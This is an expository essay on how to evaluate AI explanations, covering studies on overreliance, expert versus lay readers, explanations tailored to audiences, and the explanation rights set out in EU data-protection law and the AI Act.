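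The value of these explanations depends on what an evaluator measures. They made decisions worse as measured by repayment, because people gave up profitable choices, but they helped loan officers who looked at them notice and resist discrimination. A laboratory test that shows everyone the explanation would overstate this benefit for a bank whose staff earn bonuses on repayment, since those staff may choose not to look.

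People may also skip explanations that would help them make more accurate decisions. In a second experiment, Chan's participants undervalued explanations that complemented their private information. Suppose a loan officer knows that an applicant started a new job last week. She can't tell from the AI's prediction alone whether it accounts for the new job. If the explanation cites unemployment, she knows the prediction is out of date. To see the explanation's value in advance, she has to imagine what it might contain and what she would do in each case. Chan found that participants failed to reason this way.

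How many people open an explanation can matter as much as its quality. If an explanation improves readers' accuracy by 3.3 points but only one user in five reads it, the average improvement across all users is less than 0.7 points. A field test should compare everyone who could open an explanation with a group who could not, and record how many people opened it. Comparing readers with non-readers could bias the result, because people who open an explanation may already doubt the answer.

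### Heat maps in a factory and on X-rays

In at least one pair of experiments, explanations improved the work of their intended users. In *Explainable AI Improves Task Performance in Human–AI Collaboration* (2024), Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues had factory workers look for defects in electronic products and radiologists look for lesions in chest X-rays. Some participants saw only the AI's assessment, and others also saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced it. The heat maps improved performance by 7.7 percentage points in the factory experiment and 4.7 in the medical one. Under Doshi-Velez and Kim's scheme, these are application-grounded evaluations because the intended users did a realistic version of their own task.

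It is unclear whether written explanations would have done as well. A heat map shows a worker where to look, and she can check the spot in a second or two. A sentence about a faulty connection gives her a reason to reject the product, but she still has to find the connection. The MIT Solve rationales were even harder for evaluators to check quickly, particularly on subjective criteria.

*Fool Me Once?* (2024) compared text, heat maps and a combination of both as aids for reading chest X-rays. Text alone led to overreliance, and adding a heat map reduced it. The study also varied whether the explanations were correct. Explanations helped when their correctness matched that of the AI's answer. People did worse when a right answer came with an explanation full of errors, and they were misled when a correct explanation accompanied a wrong answer. For example, a model might wrongly diagnose pneumonia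 but accurately describe a cloudy patch in the left lung. The description would pass a fact-check, but it could make a doctor more likely to accept the wrong diagnosis.

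## Do experts and lay people need different explanations?

A radiologist, a medical student and a patient may all read the same explanation of an X-ray, and an evaluation result from one of them may not hold for the others. Evaluators usually divide readers into experts and lay people. The explanation a reader needs also depends on what she has to do with the system's output.

### Five audiences for one drone

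Nejadgholi and colleagues take a list of five audiences from Tomsett and colleagues (2018). Creators own or develop the system, operators give it inputs and receive its outputs, executors make decisions based on those outputs, and examiners audit it. The fifth audience is decision subjects. The term usually means the people a decision is about, such as loan applicants, but Nejadgholi and colleagues define them as people whose data helped to train the model. Tomsett and colleagues rightly kept these two groups apart, because an applicant's records may never have been in the training data.

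Nejadgholi and colleagues illustrate the roles with a system that looks for unusual events in drone images. In one image, a bus stands across a roundabout. GPT-4o flags an anomaly, describes how traffic normally circulates, contrasts this with the bus's position, and reports high confidence. The table gives each audience's question and a test that would follow from it. The first four questions come from Nejadgholi and colleagues, who give none for the decision subject. The last question and all the tests are suggestions.

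| Audience | Question about the bus | Possible test of the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Why is this unusual? | Does the operator dismiss more false alarms without missing real ones? |
| Creator | Why did the model flag it? | Do developers find a planted fault sooner? |
| Executor, such as a field agent | What is happening, and how should I respond? | Does the agent choose a suitable response in time? |
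| Examiner | Does the decision follow policy, and did the system reach it in a valid way? | Does the auditor find breaches of the rules? |
| Decision subject, such as the bus driver | Why did the system flag me, and can I contest it? | Can the driver spot a mistake in the record? |

The same explanation can pass one of these tests and fail another. The image in the example has red boxes around moving objects. Suppose the model flagged the bus only because its box was unusually large. The explanation about blocked traffic would still tell a field agent what was happening on the road, but a developer who relied on it would look for the fault in the wrong place.

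### Subject, system and case

People in the same role also differ in what they know. A cardiologist knows about hearts, and a machine-learning engineer knows about models. A patient with chest pain may know little about either, but he knows his own case, including when the pain began.

Knowledge of the subject, of the case and of AI should each help a reader with a different check. Knowing medicine helps her notice a false claim about arteries, and knowing the patient helps her notice that the system has the wrong age. A reader who knows about AI has more reason to doubt that a fluent explanation describes what the model computed.

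Studies often mix these kinds of knowledge. For instance, a study may sort participants into AI experts, finance experts and non-experts, even though an AI expert may know nothing about finance. If the groups differ, researchers can't tell which kind of knowledge caused the difference.

### Clinicians who preferred the text

The chest X-ray study *Fool Me Once?* shows that medical training does not prevent overreliance on text explanations. Its 85 participants ranged from medical students to radiology residents, and all had passed a screening that included three test X-rays. Each participant judged 80 images, 20 with each of four kinds of support: the AI's finding alone, the finding with a text explanation, the finding with a heat map, or the finding with both. The AI was right 70% of the time.

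When the AI was wrong, participants were 7.3 percentage points less accurate with text alone than with text and a heat map, and 6.2 points less accurate than with a heat map alone. Across all images, accuracy did not differ significantly among the four kinds of support, partly because text also led people to accept correct findings that came with poor explanations.

Participants' preferences would have been a bad guide. On average, they ranked text alone first and heat maps last, even below having no explanation. They also believed that the system with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although the researchers had made all the systems equally accurate.

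The study left out specialist radiologists because the researchers wanted people who knew enough to question the AI but would still pay attention to it. The main analysis doesn't test whether residents were less swayed by the text than students, but it does estimate that, within this range of training, accuracy varied more between images than between participants. If an average participant got an average image right 75% of the time, a participant who was a standard deviation better would get it right about 79% of the time. An image that was a standard deviation easier would raise the figure to about 84%.

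### Doctors who would not repeat the explanation

Specialists can give explanations reasonable ratings and still not want to use them. In *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support*, Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues (2025) recruited eight physicians from two German epilepsy departments. The physicians read ten real cases of people who had briefly lost consciousness. Each patient had had an epileptic seizure, a faint or a psychogenic seizure, which looks epileptic but has a psychological cause.

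For every case, a program filled in three sentence templates. The first gave two facts in favour of the diagnosis, the second described changes that would have led to each of the other diagnoses, and the third gave facts that ruled those diagnoses out. The physicians rated each explanation from 1 to 5, and found the first kind the easiest to understand and the most plausible. But when asked whether they would use a similar explanation with a colleague, most gave all three kinds low scores.

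In interviews, the physicians said they had no information about how reliable the explanations were or how certain the prediction was. They also disliked getting the same kinds of argument for easy and difficult cases, and some suggested more detail for less experienced doctors. Their own explanations often described a case as typical of a diagnosis, which none of the templates could do. The physicians also often ruled out the alternatives in their own explanations but gave low marks to the template that did this, so copying the form of an expert's argument was not enough to satisfy them.

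The way the program selected facts helped raise the plausibility ratings. If an influential fact was not on a list that medical experts had approved for the diagnosis, the program replaced it with a less influential one that was. This makes an explanation more acceptable to doctors but less faithful to the model. The physicians also needed little support, since all eight agreed on the correct diagnosis in eight of the ten cases. The study measures whether explanations meet a professional standard, but it does not show whether they would help doctors with diagnoses they find hard.

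Specialists are also better placed to notice false content. In *Understanding on the Edge* (Akbarova, Dobslaw and Feldt, 2026), 27 software professionals rated GPT-4.1's explanations of why a small change to an input changes a program's output, such as why an email address becomes invalid when it has two dots in a row. Overall, 63.5% of the ratings were positive. One explanation contained an invented claim. Its median rating was 2 out of 5 for usefulness but 3 for correctness, so at least half of the raters did not mark it as incorrect. Like the physicians, these professionals wanted the depth of an explanation to suit the reader's expertise.

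### Faith in numbers

Knowing about AI may not make readers more critical of what a system reports about itself. *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) compared people with and without a background in AI and found that both groups had unwarranted faith in numbers.

In the study that *Explainability Pitfalls* (2021) describes, an AI agent explained its actions in words with a justification, in words without one, or only in numbers. The numbers were Q-values, which estimate how much future reward an action will bring, shown without context. Some people without an AI background took the numbers as a sign of intelligence because they could not understand them. According to He's (2021) summary of an early version of the study, people with and without an AI background both found uses for the explanations that the designers had not intended. Both groups liked humanlike explanations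 but had different ideas of what counts as humanlike.

This complicates the physicians' request for information about certainty. A probability of 87% may help a doctor judge when to be careful, or it may only make the system look more scientific. An evaluator can find out by showing one group of readers the model's real probabilities, a second group the same probabilities shuffled between cases, and a third group no probabilities. The test should include AI professionals too. If the first two groups both trust the system more than the third, the numbers raise trust without informing readers.

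### Claims people had seen before

In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), familiarity with the case made no detectable difference. The 208 participants, who were not professional fact-checkers, each read eight claims, including one that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. An AI system judged each claim true or false, and half of its verdicts were wrong. Participants chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. They could open two evidence documents, and some also saw a written explanation of the verdict or of the system's uncertainty.

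The table shows how often participants used the AI's verdict.

| What participants saw | Some prior knowledge of the claim | No prior knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict and certainty only | 53.5% | 55.7% |
| Explanation of the verdict | 55.3% | 59.2% |
| Explanation of the uncertainty | 50.8% | 52.6% |

None of these differences between people with and without prior knowledge is significant, but the study was a weak test of familiarity. The researchers had removed claims that seemed too familiar in a pilot study and told participants to treat every claim as new. People were confident that they already knew the answer in only 2.5% of cases. Most of those with "some prior knowledge" had only come across something similar.

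Overall agreement also can't show whether people who were familiar with a claim were better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. The exam study by Palod and colleagues is more informative here because it broke down accuracy by familiarity, though its groups were small.

Familiarity with a claim affected what people found useful. When they knew nothing about the claim, they rated the explanation of the verdict as more useful than a bare restatement of it (5.24 against 4.60 out of 7). The difference was smaller and not significant when they had some knowledge.

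### Explanations written for a profile

Language models make it easy to write a separate version for each audience. *Mind the Prompt* (Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues, 2026) presents COMPASS, a system that tailors explanations of plans that divide work between robots and people on a building site or a farm. It sets the level of detail, tone and format based on the reader's profile, feedback from similar readers, and an estimate of the reader's attention and understanding.

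In the first survey, 32 people rated an explanation written for their profile. They then chose the level of detail, tone and format they preferred, and rated a new version. The table combines the ratings of all three features for both plans.

| Readers | Ratings that rose | Unchanged | Ratings that fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 non-experts | 33 | 25 | 20 |
| 15 AI experts | 45 | 24 | 21 |
| 4 experts in finance or management | 7 | 5 | 12 |

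More ratings rose than fell among AI experts and non-experts, but the evidence for adaptation is weak. People rated how appropriate the first version was and whether the second was better, so the two scores measure different things. No comparison group got a second version without the requested changes. Among finance and management experts, more ratings fell than rose, but that group had only four people.

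The survey does show that "detailed" is a relative term. For the building plan, 19 experts in AI, finance or management got a version that the model had written "in high detail", but 12 of them called it a summary. Vázquez and colleagues suggest that this was because the readers had nothing to compare it with. For the farm plan, 13 of the 19 recognized the high-detail version as detailed.

In a second survey, five academics with computer science backgrounds read 72 explanations and guessed whether each was meant for an AI expert, a finance or administration expert, or a non-expert. Vázquez and colleagues report that 49.8% of the guesses were right for the building plan and 62.4% for the farm plan, compared with 33% by chance. The averages from their breakdown by profile are only about 45% and 57%, perhaps because the higher figures leave out "unsure" answers.

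The explanations for non-experts were the hardest to recognize, at 36.7% for the building plan and 23.3% for the farm plan. They often kept terms such as "Pareto optimality", which means that a plan can't be improved in one respect without getting worse in another. The study's design contributed to this result, because the researchers combined every profile with every tone, so half of the explanations for non-experts came from a prompt that asked for a technical tone. We can't tell from this survey whether non-experts would have understood the explanations, because none took part.

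Joshi and colleagues found a similar result with explanations for different school levels. Readers ask for different depths of explanation, but neither COMPASS survey tested whether people make better decisions with a version written for their profile. An experiment could test this by randomly assigning the expert and plain versions among both experts and non-experts. Writing separate versions would be worth the extra work if each group did best with its own, but one text would be enough if everyone did best with the plain version.

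### What the law asks for the person concerned

People subject to a decision know their own circumstances but usually can't inspect the model. European law entitles some of them to an explanation. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on one such claim in case C-203/22. A mobile-phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment.

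The ruling interprets the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. A person can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court suggested that telling the person how far different data would have changed the result could be enough. If a company claims an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must submit the information to the authority or court, which weighs the competing interests.

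Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions that seriously affect a person and are based on certain high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, credit and public benefits. The Act, adopted in 2024, set Article 86 to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for these systems, to December 2027 at the latest. The proposal left Article 86's own date unchanged, but the article depends on the rules that define a high-risk system, so anyone who wants to rely on it would need to check which of those rules are in force.

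Article 86 also covers decisions a person makes with the help of an AI system. A self-explanation alone can't meet the article's standard for these decisions, because the model has no record of how much weight the loan officer gave its advice.

Neither text prescribes a test of intelligibility, but the ruling suggests one. Suppose a company tells a rejected applicant that she would have got the contract if she had lived at her address for two years instead of six months. The evaluator first reruns the credit model with two years to see whether the decision changes, because the explanation has to describe what the company did. This step matters more if a language model wrote the explanation, since language models often fail to predict which small change would reverse their own answers.

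Next, people like the applicant read the explanation and predict the result for several similar customers, while a control group makes the same predictions without it. The evaluator then plants a mistake in the record, such as six months at an address where the applicant has lived for five years, and asks readers what they would contest. This part matters most because the explanation is supposed to let people challenge the decision. Neither a readability score nor asking readers whether they accept the refusal would show whether they can do so.

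### When can lay participants stand in?

Explanations of credit decisions are meant for lay people, so lawyers or engineers evaluating them would be stand-ins for the intended users. Experts are poor judges of whether others can easily follow an explanation, because they may not notice which terms need explaining.

For systems that experts use, studies with lay participants can test whether readers find the stated reason, understand the sentences and follow the argument. Lay participants can also stand in for experts when the task supplies the knowledge it requires. In the fact-checking experiment, for example, participants had the evidence in front of them, and 64% opened both documents for every claim. They used 73% of the AI's right verdicts and only 36% of its wrong ones.

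Lay participants can't judge whether a medical claim is true, whether an explanation leaves out an important symptom, or whether a colleague would accept it. Researchers also can't use them to learn how often experts will rely on the system, because experts often have their own answer before they see the AI's. In the study by Khanna and colleagues, explanations affected medical students who already favoured the right drug very differently from those who did not. Students are closer to doctors than the general public is, but specialists start with the right answer more often, so bad advice has more chances to change a right answer to a wrong one.

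Experts are scarce. If eight doctors judge ten cases each, a measured acceptance rate of 50% has a margin of error of at least 11 percentage points either way. Such a sample can show that doctors find an explanation unusable, but it is too small to detect a 5-point rise in overreliance. A sensible approach is to use a large lay sample to remove confusing versions, then have a few experts check the rest for errors and omissions. The final comparison of decisions still needs enough of the intended users. If it also includes lay participants (the MIT Solve experiment included both experts and volunteers), reporting the groups separately would show whether lay people could have replaced the experts.
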